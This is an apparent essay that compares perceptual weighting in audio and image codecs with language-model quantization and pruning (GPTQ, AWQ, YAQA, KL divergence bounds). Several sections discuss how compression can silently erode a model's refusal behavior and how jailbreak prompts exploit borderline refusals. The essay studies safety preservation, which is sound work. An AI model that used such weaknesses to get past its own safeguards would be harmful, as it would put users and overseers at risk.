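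The last column, which is not part of the standard, follows from the rule that an optimal code leaves the same weighted distortion in every component. Rounding with step Δ gives a mean squared error of about Δ²/12, so the table is optimal if the weights are proportional to 1/Δ². With these weights, an error in the slowest horizontal pattern counts about 81 times as much as an equal error in the finest one.

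JPEG's weights came from viewing experiments that measured the amplitude at which people begin to notice each pattern. The weights depend on the display and the viewing distance, and an encoder may use a different table of weights. A JPEG file normally applies one brightness table to the whole picture, while an audio encoder computes new thresholds for every block.

### What the experiments cover

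Researchers measure masking by playing people one sound and finding the level at which they can just hear a second one. *Audio Coding with an Excitation Pattern Distortion Measure* (Der, 2005) points out that the classic thresholds strictly hold only for the kind of sound used in the experiment, such as a tone against a band of noise. Engineers also apply them to music. Noll expects this to work for most recordings but fail for some, so he wants codecs to keep coding noise well below the estimated threshold.

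*Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio*, by Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues, describes how an encoder can add audible noise before the click of a castanet. The encoder processes sound in blocks, and when a block begins before the click, the rounding noise spreads over the whole block. A loud sound masks only the noise in the five milliseconds or so before it, so listeners hear any earlier noise in the silence. Encoders now switch to shorter blocks when a sudden sound arrives.

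Another case involved Suzanne Vega's song "Tom's Diner", a nearly monophonic recording. Brandenburg and colleagues got good quality from a codec with one channel, but much worse quality when they coded the left and right channels separately at twice the total bit rate. The noise in each channel was below that channel's threshold, so it was harmless alone. But when both channels played together, the voice seemed to come from the middle and the noise from all around, which made the noise audible.

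Because the models are imperfect, blind tests have remained the final check. In Johnston's test, 43 people heard pairs of clips, one original and one coded at 4 bits per sample instead of 16, and tried to pick the original. They were right 47% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Many complained that the clips all sounded the same. Johnston had also hidden a few pairs in which one clip contained artificial noise 60 dB below the music, and listeners picked the clean clip in those pairs 87% of the time. Without these pairs, the 47% could have meant that the listeners were inattentive or that the equipment was poor.

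The MPEG committee chose clips that are difficult to compress for its tests. Pan reports that expert listeners still could not reliably tell the originals from copies a sixth of the size. Researchers also use blind tests to compare distortion measures. Der proposed a measure based on the activity a sound causes along the inner ear, and in listening tests it gave better quality than the noise-to-mask ratio at the same bit rate.

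### From perception to a sensitivity matrix

A perceptual measure can be complicated, but for small errors it usually reduces to the form E′HE. Let d(x, x̂) be a smooth measure of the perceived difference between an original x and its copy x̂ = x + e. It is zero when e is zero and never negative, so it has a minimum there and its first derivatives vanish. The first term left in its Taylor expansion is quadratic:

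d(x, x + e) ≈ ½ e′H(x)e,

where H(x) contains the second derivatives of d. The factor ½ can be absorbed into H.

The measures described so far are all special cases of e′He. For squared error, H is the identity matrix. Dividing the noise energy in each band by the masking threshold T_k and summing gives a diagonal H with entries 1/T_k, and JPEG's table corresponds to entries 1/Δ². In the 1993 demonstration, the two noise signals had the same squared error but very different values of e′He.

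Fernández-Menduiña, Pavez and Ortega (2025), in *Image Coding for Machines via Feature-Preserving Rate-Distortion Optimization*, show that the remainder of the quadratic approximation to d is at most (M/6)‖e‖³, where M bounds the third derivatives of d. Halving the error e divides the quadratic term by four and this bound by eight, so the approximation is most reliable at high bit rates, where errors are small.

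The derivation also requires a smooth measure. The share of prompts on which a compressed model and its original reply differently is not smooth, because under greedy decoding a reply changes abruptly when a different token becomes the most probable. The squared change in p, the probability that a reply opens with a refusal, is a smooth substitute. For small rounding errors E, it is approximately E′(∇p ∇p′)E, where ∇p is the gradient of p with respect to the weights. Averaging ∇p ∇p′ over a set of prompts gives a sensitivity matrix for refusal, of the same type that Gao and colleagues derived for a model's outputs in general.

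### When a neural network is the viewer

Software now analyzes many images that people rarely look at, such as footage from traffic cameras. In coding for machines, the codec is designed to preserve what a neural network needs to recognize objects in the restored image. The error weights then come from the network, so no viewing experiment is necessary.

Fernández-Menduiña and colleagues define distortion as ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖², where f(x) is the list of the network's features, the numbers that its early layers compute from an image x. They prove that this distance limits the change in performance on the task, provided the network's output cannot change arbitrarily fast. For a small error e, the distortion is close to ‖Je‖², where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel. So H is J′J, up to a constant factor. Pixels that strongly affect the features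 get a high weight, and in practice these are mostly the pixels around objects.

The full Jacobian is far too large to compute because the networks in the study have between 100,000 and 100 million features. The researchers combine the features into eight random sums and differentiate only those, which preserves the distances well enough to rank the encoder's options. They also add ordinary squared error with an adjustable weight τ, which changes H to J′J + τI and keeps the picture acceptable to people.

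Compared with squared error alone, the method saved up to 17% of the bits at the same recognition accuracy. The gain depended on which network supplied the weights. In one experiment, the researchers tuned one network to detect people and another to detect fruit, and used the features of each to compress both kinds of image. They also tried a network trained without labels, which had learned general properties of images. The savings for detection were:

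| Network that supplied the weights | Bits saved when detecting people | Bits saved when detecting fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on people | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Tuned on fruit | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Trained without labels | 3.0% | 4.3% |

Weights from the wrong network lost more than half of the gain but still did better than squared error. The general network came second on both tasks, so it is a reasonable choice when the task is unknown.

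An older method computes the features of each image block separately, without the quadratic approximation. Fernández-Menduiña and colleagues found that the distortion it measures can rise as the encoder uses more bits, because neural networks are nonlinear. Their measure avoids this problem because it is quadratic by construction. But this applies only to the approximation, and the network's actual response to a larger error can still be irregular.

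### Matching each item or matching a distribution

All these measures compare an original with its own copy. A codec can also aim for copies that are typical of real sounds or images, whether or not each one matches its original. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, showed that the two aims conflict. They add a second constraint to the rate-distortion function:

R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), with average distortion at most D and d(p_X, p_X̂) at most P.

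Here p_X is the distribution of originals, p_X̂ is the distribution of copies, and d measures how far apart they are. Blau and Michaeli say copies have good perceptual quality when d is small, because a viewer who sees only the copies could not tell them from real images. At a fixed rate, lowering P generally raises D, which is called the rate-distortion-perception tradeoff.

A normally distributed value with variance σ² shows why. If the decoder receives no bits, it minimizes squared error by always outputting the mean, for an error of σ². But those outputs are all identical, so they don't match the original distribution. To match it, the decoder has to output random draws, which doubles the error to 2σ². Blau and Michaeli prove that requiring a perfect match never more than doubles the lowest achievable squared error. The increase shrinks quickly as the rate grows. At one bit per value,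 the lowest error is 0.25σ² without the matching requirement and 0.268σ² with it.

Some audio codecs already make this trade. Brandenburg and colleagues explain that in high-efficiency versions of AAC, the successor to MP3, the decoder recreates the high frequencies instead of receiving them directly. It copies the lower frequencies upward and adjusts their loudness using a few kilobits per second of extra information. The result sounds full even though its waveform differs from the original.

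Ananthabhotla, Ewert and Paradiso (2019) argue in *Towards a Perceptual Loss* that requiring generated sounds to match the distribution of real ones can be too strict a standard of quality, because a network trained to tell the two apart may pick up on differences that nobody can hear. They trained an audio model with a loss based on a neural network that imitates an MP3 encoder, and listeners preferred its output to that of a model trained with absolute error.

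This distinction matters for refusal. Equal refusal rates show only that the distributions match, because newly refused prompts can offset newly answered ones. Measuring the rates separately for harmful and harmless prompts reveals some of these changes, and comparing the two models prompt by prompt reveals all of them. KL divergence averaged over the same prompts is an item-by-item comparison in this sense, because it compares the two models' predictions after identical text.

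### What the comparison with codecs requires

The parts of a codec have rough counterparts in model compression:

| Codec | Model compression |
|---|---|
| Sound or image | Weights of the original model |
| Rounding noise | Rounding error E |
| Listener, viewer or recognition network | Whoever or whatever labels the replies |
| Masking threshold | The error a behavior can tolerate |
| Listening and viewing experiments | Measurements on calibration data and safety prompts |
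| Blind test | Safety test of the finished build |

One difference between codecs and model compression affects every row. An audio encoder has access to the sound and can fit the noise to each block, whereas a developer rounds a model's weights once, before anyone has written the prompts, and the same error E then affects every reply. H therefore has to be an average over prompts. Coding for machines, in which an intact network reads a compressed image, uses similar mathematics. Model compression compresses the network instead of the input, so the derivatives are with respect to weights instead of pixels.

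Whether the codecs' success carries over depends on four conditions, which experiments can check.

The first condition is a known judge. Human hearing varies little enough that codec designers can use one set of thresholds for all listeners. But they cannot know how loud a listener will set the volume, and Brandenburg and colleagues say this is why commercial encoders mostly disregard the threshold of hearing. Judges of refusal vary more, from phrase matching to language models with different instructions. Researchers can test the condition by deriving weights from one judge and one set of harmful prompts, then measuring how much of the benefit remains with other judges and prompts.

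Weighting errors also helps only if the errors that matter are concentrated in a small region. An audio encoder gains by moving noise from bands where it is audible to bands where it is not. If refusal depended about equally on all of a model's weights, there would be nowhere better to move the error, and the best allocation would give every weight the same number of bits. This can be tested by storing the weights thought to be important more precisely, taking the bits from the rest, and comparing the compressed model with one that protects a random set of weights of the same size.

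The third condition is that harm grows predictably with error. Lowering the noise-to-mask ratio in a band makes the noise there harder to hear, so an encoder can rely on the ratio without a listener. The "Tom's Diner" example shows that this relationship can fail when errors combine, and the block-by-block features show that it can also fail when a neural network is the judge. The equivalent test for model compression is whether compressed models with higher measured distortion also flip more often between refusing and answering, across methods and bit widths.

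Finally, codec designers can assume that nobody chose the input to expose the codec's weak spots, even though some sounds, such as castanets, are hard for MP3 to encode. But people who want harmful answers from a chat model search for prompts that work, and they can try thousands. An average over typical prompts is then a poor guide to how the model will behave on the prompts it will actually face, and the worst case matters more. Testing the worst case requires attacks aimed at the specific compressed model, because prompts collected from attacks on the original can miss weaknesses that compression introduced.

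## The case for preserving the whole output distribution

Unlike a codec designer, an engineer who tries to match a language model's whole output distribution doesn't have to find out what people notice, because everything the model does, including refusing, comes from the probabilities it gives to the next token. Tseng and colleagues say the goal of quantization is to make the compressed model's output distribution as close as possible to the original's. If the two distributions agree after every possible text, the compressed model gives every reply the same probability as the original does, so it refuses each request exactly as often as the original, no matter who labels the replies.

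Preserving the whole output distribution also preserves behaviors that nobody has thought to test. The usual safety tests leave out privacy leaks and long manipulative conversations, but a copy with the original's output distribution would handle both as the original does. The results of the developer's safety tests on the original would also apply to the copy, including any failures, since a jailbreak that works on the original would work equally well on the copy.

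### Unchanged scores, changed answers

Dutta and colleagues found that a compressed model's answers can change while its accuracy stays the same, which supports preserving the whole output distribution. They think of a compressed model as a drop-in replacement for the original, so they recommend reporting two distance metrics alongside accuracy: KL divergence and the share of answers that flip between right and wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the two metrics had a rank correlation of 0.981.

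Flips roughly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers, which therefore change more often. In Llama 2 70B, the most probable option led the runner-up by 0.76 on average when the answer was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit build changed 5% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones. A changed wrong answer to a four-option question has only about one chance in three of becoming right, but wrong answers changed often enough that gains roughly offset losses. Refusal should follow the same pattern, so the requests that the original model only just refuses should be the most likely to flip.

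Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade replies to 80 two-turn questions. Compressed models with many flips gave significantly worse replies than the originals, even though their accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar.

Tseng and colleagues report that Google's 4-bit version of Gemma 3 12B, made with quantization-aware training, averaged 70.8% on five multiple-choice tests, compared with 70.2% for the original. But its KL divergence from the original was 0.089 nats, higher than that of a version they had made without retraining. They conclude that Google's training produced a considerably different model. Safety tests of the original are then weaker evidence about Google's version, despite its higher score.

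### The cost of a small error

To minimize KL divergence, a compression method needs to know how the divergence depends on the rounding error E. The quadratic approximation for perceptual measures applies here too, so for small errors

KL ≈ ½E′HE.

Here H is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇ℓ ∇ℓ′, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the log-probability of a token drawn from the original model's predictions. An error counts to the extent that it changes those predictions. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* reports experiments in which the quadratic approximation held for divergences up to about 0.25 nats. Most 4-bit models fall within that range, but 2-bit models don't.

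Pruning researchers used a similar expansion decades before large language models. Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1989, expands the training loss and keeps only the diagonal of H. Removing a weight w_i means setting its error to −w_i, which raises the loss by an estimated ½H_ii·w_i². This estimate is the weight's saliency, and the method removes the weights with the lowest saliency.

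Optimal Brain Surgeon, by Hassibi and Stork, followed a few years later. It uses the whole matrix and lets the other weights adjust to make up for the one it removes. Suppose weight q must have the error e, while the other errors are free. Minimizing ½E′HE then gives

cost = e² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq), with errors E_i = e·[H⁻¹]_iq / [H⁻¹]_qq.

For pruning, e is −w_q. For quantization it is the error from rounding w_q, and the formulas are otherwise the same.

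Both methods expand the training loss, whose first derivatives are zero only if training has reached a minimum. Tseng and colleagues point out that large language models are almost never trained to a minimum. The KL divergence from the original model has its minimum at the original weights whether or not the training loss does, which is a technical argument for using it.

### The layerwise shortcut

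For a single weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, H has about 280 trillion entries. Most methods therefore use the squared error in each layer's output instead. *OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) shows this step explicitly, replacing the KL divergence with a sum of reconstruction errors over the layers. H then shrinks to X′X, which contains the correlations between the layer's inputs on the calibration text and is the same for every row of the weight matrix.

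GPTQ uses this smaller matrix in the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to calculate how far to move the remaining weights after rounding each one. Take a row with two weights, 0.34 and 0.23, and a grid with steps of 0.10. The two inputs have the same average size and a correlation of 0.8, so H has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.30, an error of −0.04. Because the inputs tend to rise and fall together, raising the second weight makes up for much of this. The formula gives an adjustment of 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, which moves the second weight to 0.262, and that rounds to 0.30:

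| Method | Stored weights | Squared error in the weights | E′HE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest value | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.0025 | 0.0044 |
| GPTQ | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.0065 | 0.0020 |

GPTQ more than halves the error in the layer's output, although its weights are further from the originals.

An earlier method chose the best order for quantizing the weights in each row separately, which was too slow for large models. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) found that a fixed order does almost as well. All rows can then share the same order and inverse matrix, and the researchers quantized a model with 175 billion weights in about four GPU-hours.

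AWQ uses only the diagonal of X′X, meaning the size of each input. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older language model, to 3 bits, and tried keeping 1% of the input channels at 16 bits:

| Channels kept at 16 bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.54 |
| 1% chosen at random | 24.23 |
| 1% with the largest weights | 22.37 |
| 1% with the largest activations | 11.39 |
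| All (the original model) | 10.86 |

The pattern matches the earlier bit-allocation example, in which protecting the wrong 1% of weights did not help. It also shows that, for general text prediction, the errors that matter can be concentrated in a small part of a model, which is one of the conditions under which a codec's weighting helps.

Storing a few channels at a different precision is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects important channels by scaling them. It multiplies the weights in an important channel by a factor s and divides the matching activation by s. The product stays the same, but the division shrinks the rounding error. With steps of 0.10, a weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.30, an error of 0.04. If the weight is first doubled to 0.68, it rounds to 0.70, and dividing by 2 gives 0.35, an error of 0.01. On average the error falls by a factor of about s, unless the scaled weight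 becomes the largest in its group and makes the steps coarser for the others. In OPT-6.7B, doubling the important channels brought perplexity down to 11.92. A factor of 4 changed the step size in 21% of cases and did slightly worse, at 12.36. AWQ therefore searches for the scaling that minimizes the error in each layer's output.

GPTQ and AWQ have counterparts in pruning. SparseGPT, by Frantar and Alistarh (2023), follows GPTQ's procedure but sets weights to zero instead of rounding them. It removes weights for which w_q²/[H⁻¹]_qq is small and adjusts the others. Wanda, by Sun and colleagues (2023), multiplies each weight's magnitude by the norm of its input and removes the weights with the lowest scores in each row, without adjusting the rest. A weight of 0.5 on an input with norm 1 scores 0.5, and a weight of 0.2 on an input with norm 4 scores 0.8, so Wanda would remove the larger weight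 first. With H = X′X, the square of this score is w_i²·H_ii, which is the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage without the factor ½.

Pruning with Wanda can also change a model's behavior while barely changing its score. When Dutta and colleagues used it on Llama 2 13B, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly the same as they removed more weights, but the number of flips rose steadily.

### Accounting for the later layers

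The layerwise shortcut gives errors in all of a layer's outputs the same weight, even if later layers amplify some and discard others. *KRONQ* (Lee, Li et al., 2026) measured how strongly the loss responds to each output of the attention matrices in Llama 2 13B and found that the squared gradients varied by orders of magnitude. *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (Toftrup, Federici et al., 2026) quantized Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and found only a weak correlation between the error in a layer's output and the KL divergence of the final output.

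A Kronecker-factored matrix is a compact way to bring the later layers back in. For one token, the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is g_i·x_j, where x_j is the input to that weight and g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to output i. An entry of the full matrix H is an average of products g_i·g_k·x_j·x_l. The approximation replaces this average with B_ik·A_jl, where A describes the inputs and B the outputs. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, A and B together have 34 million entries instead of 280 trillion. With E now written as a matrix of the same shape as the weights, the cost is

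½ tr(E′BEA).

If B is the identity matrix and A comes from the input correlations, this is GPTQ's objective. A better B penalizes errors in influential outputs more heavily. The rounding procedure can also offset an error by adjusting weights in other rows, whereas GPTQ adjusts only weights in the same row.

Tseng and colleagues built YAQA on this idea. They compute A and B from gradients on sample text, which takes around 30 GPU-hours for a model with ten billion weights in the more accurate of two versions, though far fewer sequences also work. They prove a bound on the second-order error in the final output, which tightens as the product of A and B gets closer in direction to the true H. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the KL divergence on Wikipedia text was:

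| Method | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ (in an equivalent form called LDLQ) | 0.356 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| YAQA | 0.241 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

YAQA's divergence is about a third lower at every bit width. Some recent methods also fine-tune the parameters not yet quantized to compensate for the layers that already are. With this step, YAQA's advantage narrows to about 10–20%. The difference in divergence barely shows up in accuracy at 4 bits, where the GPTQ model averaged 69.4% and both the YAQA model and the original averaged 69.8%.

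YAQA's rounding step is slow for very large matrices because the number of operations grows with the fourth power of the matrix's width. *FastKron* (Birnick and Saab, 2026) does the same kind of two-sided rounding, but the number of operations grows with the cube of the width, as in GPTQ.

The choice of A and B matters a good deal. *WaterKron and FlipFlop Hessian* (Birnick and Saab, September 2026) combines two-sided rounding with water-filling, so that rows and columns get different precision. It also shows that, in theory, the approximation multiplies the distortion at a given rate by a factor Φ, which is 1 for a perfect approximation and larger otherwise. YAQA looks for the A and B with the smallest squared difference from H, but a different pair minimizes Φ. The flip-flop algorithm finds that pair by updating A and B in turn.

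Birnick and Saab compared the choices at 2 bits per weight, using the same rounding procedure throughout. The KL divergences on Wikipedia text were:

| Model | Input correlations only | A and B chosen as in YAQA | A and B from the flip-flop algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.60 | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The flip-flop choice halves the divergence for the smallest model but lowers it by only 7% for Qwen3 8B. The YAQA-style choice does worse than the simple shortcut on both 8B models. Birnick and Saab computed the matrices from 256 text sequences, while Tseng and colleagues used about 64,000. They also took the next token from the text instead of sampling it from the model, as Tseng and colleagues did. Because of these differences, the result does not directly contradict Tseng and colleagues' results, but it does show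 that a more elaborate H can be worse than a crude one if the estimate is poor.

Toftrup and colleagues (October 2026) extend the approach to activations. YAQA's matrix describes only errors in the weights, so they instead expand the KL divergence around each layer's output, where errors from rounding both weights and activations appear. They use the result to choose the transformation applied before rounding, the step sizes, the rounding and the clipping of activations. With the weights, activations and key-value cache of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct all at 4 bits, their method reached a perplexity of 16.05, compared with 17.23 for the best competing method and 13.16 for the original model.

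Replacing the method's sensitivity matrix with a GPTQ-style one raised the perplexity to 16.83 on this model but barely changed it on Qwen3 8B, from 10.43 to 10.42. Most of the method's advantage on Qwen3 8B must therefore come from its other parts. Both recent papers suggest that a better matrix helps some models a lot and others very little.

The gains can be large at very low rates. Lee and colleagues report that GPTQ's 2-bit build of Llama 3 70B was useless, with a perplexity above 2,000, while KRONQ's reached 7.93. But all of these comparisons use ordinary text and standard benchmarks, so concluding that refusal has also improved requires an argument that lower divergence leads to safer behavior.

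### How much a small divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality provides part of that argument. For any event A, such as the reply being a refusal,

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(KL/2),

where P and Q are the original's and the compressed model's distributions. The inequality holds for all events at once, so it covers every judge and every behavior. But because of the square root, a small divergence allows a fairly large change. At 0.005 nats the limit is √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. Cutting the divergence by 30%, as YAQA roughly does, lowers the limit by only 16%.

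The limit of five percentage points applies to a single token. The divergence between two distributions over whole replies is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over replies sampled from the original model. Eight tokens at 0.005 nats each add up to 0.04 nats, so the probability that the first eight tokens form a refusal can change by up to 14 points. If a judge reads 200 tokens, the probability of a given verdict can change by up to 71 points.

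The next table applies the same calculation to the builds of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as if their average divergence on Wikipedia text also held for replies to harmful requests:

| Divergence per token | Build | Largest change over one token | Largest change over eight tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Example above | 5 points | 14 points |
| 0.013 | YAQA, 4 bits | 8 points | 23 points |
| 0.019 | GPTQ, 4 bits | 10 points | 28 points |
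| 0.044 | YAQA, 3 bits | 15 points | 42 points |

These are worst cases, and how close a model can come to them depends on the request. If the original refuses half the time, a fall to 45% requires a divergence of 0.00503 nats, so a model can almost reach the worst case. If the original refuses 99% of the time, the same divergence allows a fall only to about 97.7%. A small divergence therefore protects firm refusals well but borderline ones poorly, and jailbreaks are written to turn firm refusals into borderline ones.

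Greedy decoding has a similar threshold. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* relates changes in the most probable token to total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The most probable token can change only if the total variation is at least half of that token's lead over the runner-up. By Pinsker's inequality, a token with a lead of more than 10 percentage points therefore remains the most probable at a divergence of 0.005 nats, but one with a smaller lead may not.

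Real compression methods stay well below the theoretical limits. The same study compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of tokens at which the most probable choice changed was between 0.13 and 0.57 times the square root of the average divergence, depending on the model and the text. At an average divergence of 0.005 nats, that is about 1–4% of tokens.

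The study also found that compression affects close decisions much as random noise does. Where the lead was small, compression reduced it 50.4% of the time and increased it the rest of the time. This is good evidence for the position, because it means compression does not usually single out particular decisions. But the texts were Wikipedia articles, math problems and general-knowledge questions, so the result may not extend to refusals.

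An average can also hide where the divergence falls. On the math problems, most tokens were nearly certain and a few accounted for most of the divergence. In an extreme case, an average of 0.005 nats over 1,000 tokens could come from 5 nats at one token and none at the others, which is enough to lower the probability of a refusal opening from 99% to below 1%. The study recommends reporting total variation instead of KL divergence when comparing results across different texts. Among pairs of builds measured on different models and texts, the build with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in 10.8% of cases, compared with 1.3% for the build with the lower total variation. But total variation is also averaged over tokens, so it can still hide a large change at a single token.

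A further objection is that KL divergence doesn't distinguish improvements from damage. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested 69 quantized builds of two models on coding, math and other tasks. Over all the builds, a higher divergence went with lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among builds close to the original, the correlation was 0.00 for one model and a statistically insignificant −0.24 for the other. The researchers explain this by separating the number of changed outcomes from their direction. If v of N outcomes change and a fraction f of the changes are improvements, the score changes by

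v(2f − 1)/N.

Among the builds close to the original, divergence still correlated with v (0.94 and 0.55) but predicted f poorly.

This is not a failure for someone who wants a faithful copy, since any departure from the original counts against the copy. The formula also applies to refusal. If the model's response switches between refusing and complying on 40 of 1,000 prompts, the refusal rate can fall by at most 4 percentage points. A sufficiently low divergence therefore limits how far the refusal rate can move in either direction, but a build with somewhat lower divergence than another is not necessarily safer. Whether low-divergence builds keep their refusals has to be measured, which a later section covers.

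### Calibration text as a weighting

If the divergence were zero on every input, the choice of inputs would not matter. In practice it is above zero, and a compression method minimizes its average over a calibration sample. If a share π of the sample consists of harmful requests, the sensitivity matrix is

H = (1 − π)·H_ordinary + π·H_harmful.

When π is zero, an error that changes the predictions only on harmful requests adds nothing to the measured distortion. Minimizing the distortion therefore doesn't limit this error, and may even increase it if that reduces errors elsewhere.

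In the two-weight example, GPTQ raised the second weight because the two inputs had a correlation of 0.8 on the calibration text. If the correlation is −0.8 on harmful requests, GPTQ's weights have an error E′HE of 0.0110 there, compared with 0.0006 for simple rounding. The adjustment that halved the error on the calibration text therefore makes it about nineteen times as large on harmful requests. Lin and colleagues warn that GPTQ can overfit its calibration sample in this way. They expect AWQ to be less vulnerable because it uses only the average size of each input.

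Calibration samples typically consist of documents, not conversations in which a model refuses a request. Birnick and Saab took theirs from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and other texts, and Toftrup and colleagues used educational web pages. Measured divergence also depends on the text. Birnick and Saab's best build of Qwen3 8B had a divergence of 0.25 nats on the calibration text and 0.42 on Wikipedia, so measuring divergence on one text doesn't establish how faithful a build is.

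A defender of this position could reasonably reply that the calibration text should resemble what users write, but such text weights harmful requests by how common they are, and they may be rare compared with the damage a wrong answer can do. Raising their share from one in a thousand to one in ten makes the weights that matter only for those requests about 100 times as important, so the bit-allocation formula gives each of those weights 3.3 more bits. Anyone who does this is already partway to a safety-weighted objective. Experiments with calibration data, also discussed later, test how much it helps in practice.

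Even then, KL divergence penalizes every change in the replies to harmful requests, including changes that don't affect whether the model refuses. Suppose the original model opens its reply with "I" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 39% of the time, both leading to a refusal, and begins to answer the remaining 1% of the time. A compressed version that moves ten percentage points from "I" to "Sorry" refuses just as often, and its divergence at that token is 0.020 nats. Another version that moves three points from "I" to beginning an answer is four times as likely to start complying, but its divergence is lower, at 0.017 nats.

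## The case for giving safety behavior extra weight

Developers add refusal late, by making small adjustments to the weights of a base model. Supporters of giving safety behavior extra weight argue that this makes refusal unusually fragile. If distortion is measured only by the size of an error, these adjustments count as noise, so rounding can undo them while leaving the base model's knowledge intact. KL divergence doesn't give refusal special weight either, so supporters conclude that the compression objective has to include refusal explicitly.

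For small errors, this amounts to adding a term to the sensitivity matrix:

H = H_general + λ·H_safety,

where λ sets how much extra an error counts when it disturbs safety. As the earlier bit-allocation example showed, protecting a few important weights is cheap, so the main difficulty is finding H_safety. Researchers have looked for it, or for a substitute, in the base model, in harmful prompts and in the model's activations.

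### What rounding does to a small update

*DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single weight to show how compression can undo training. Training moves the weight from 5.0 to 5.3, and rounding to whole numbers moves it back to 5.0. This erases the update, yet the squared error is only 0.09. Rounding up to 6.0 would preserve the update's direction, but the squared error would be 0.49, so a method that minimizes squared error rounds to 5.0.

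Comparing the updates instead of the weights doesn't help, as long as the comparison uses squared error. The update after rounding is W_rounded − W_base, and the update before rounding is W_aligned − W_base. When one subtracts the second from the first, W_base cancels:

(W_rounded − W_base) − (W_aligned − W_base) = W_rounded − W_aligned.

Squared error therefore does not depend on the base model. Yu and colleagues at Tencent replace it with two measures that do. The sign preservation rate is the share of weights whose update has the same sign before and after rounding. An update that becomes zero counts as a failure. Cosine similarity treats all the updates in a matrix as one long vector and compares its direction before and after rounding, with 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one.

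The measures can disagree. Suppose training moves two weights from 5.0 and 3.0 to 5.3 and 3.1, and only whole numbers are available:

| Stored weights | Squared error | Signs preserved | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 0.10 | 0 of 2 | undefined |
| 6, 3 | 0.50 | 1 of 2 | 0.95 |
| 6, 4 | 1.30 | 2 of 2 | 0.89 |

Each measure ranks a different row best. The sign rate does not account for magnitude, so it does not penalize an update that is ten times too large in the second weight.

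Delta-Aware Quantization, the method that Yu and colleagues built on these measures, searches for a better scale for each weight matrix rather than choosing how to round individual weights. It tries five multiples of the usual scale, then ten more near the best of those, and keeps the one with the highest sign rate or cosine similarity. The search requires the base model's weights but no calibration text, and the compressed model takes up no extra space.

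The researchers tested the method on DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, after training it on a small set of dialogues in a distinctive style. They then rounded the weights to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, with one scale per block. Graders' rubrics scored the style and the model's general ability from 0 to 2:

| Model | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| Trained model, 16 bits | 1.709 | 1.438 |
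| FP8, usual scale | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| FP8, scale chosen by squared error | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| FP8, scale chosen by cosine similarity | 1.647 | 1.463 |
| FP8, scale chosen by sign rate | 1.718 | 1.380 |

Choosing the scale by squared error erased nearly all of the style, while general ability, if anything, rose. The table gives the lowest of three results for squared error and the highest for the two new measures, each from a different search range. The gap is still wide in every case, since squared error never scored above 0.516 and the sign rate never scored below 1.571. With one scale per channel, the sign rate scored 1.761, compared with 1.399 for an FP8 version of AWQ.

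This pilot tested style, not safety, in one model at 8 bits. It probably also exaggerates the effect, because the base weights already lay on an FP8 grid. DeepSeek published them in FP8, and Yu and colleagues converted them to 16 bits before using them, which left them on that grid, just as writing 5 as 5.0 leaves it a whole number. The scale with the least squared error may be one that recovers this grid, and rounding to the grid erases many small updates. That would explain why the style score fell almost to the base model's. Most base models have 16-bit weights that don't lie on such a grid.

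When the base weights are spread evenly between grid points, rounding preserves small updates on average. Suppose ten weights are spread evenly from 5.05 to 5.95, and training adds 0.3 to each. Before the update, five round to 5 and five round to 6. Afterwards, two round to 5 and eight round to 6. Three rounded weights have moved by a whole step and seven haven't moved, so the average change is 0.3, the same as the update. But rounding also adds noise to the individual updates, and this noise can be much larger than the updates themselves.

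*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) found that quantization can preserve nearly all of a training update and still change the behavior it produced. The models tested had picked up a preference for pandas from training data with no visible connection to the animal. Two quantization methods, HQQ and NF4, kept 99.8% and 99.4% of the update along its original direction, but HQQ strengthened the preference and NF4 weakened it. The study links this to differences in how the two methods arrange their rounding errors.

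The same study also rounded only the output layer, to 3 bits. Training had not changed this layer, but rounding it reduced how often the trained models chose pandas from 53–56% to 41–42%, while the base model's rate hardly changed. Delta-Aware Quantization cannot guide the rounding of such a layer, because it relies on the weight update from training, which is zero there. A matrix derived from the model's outputs would at least reflect the error.

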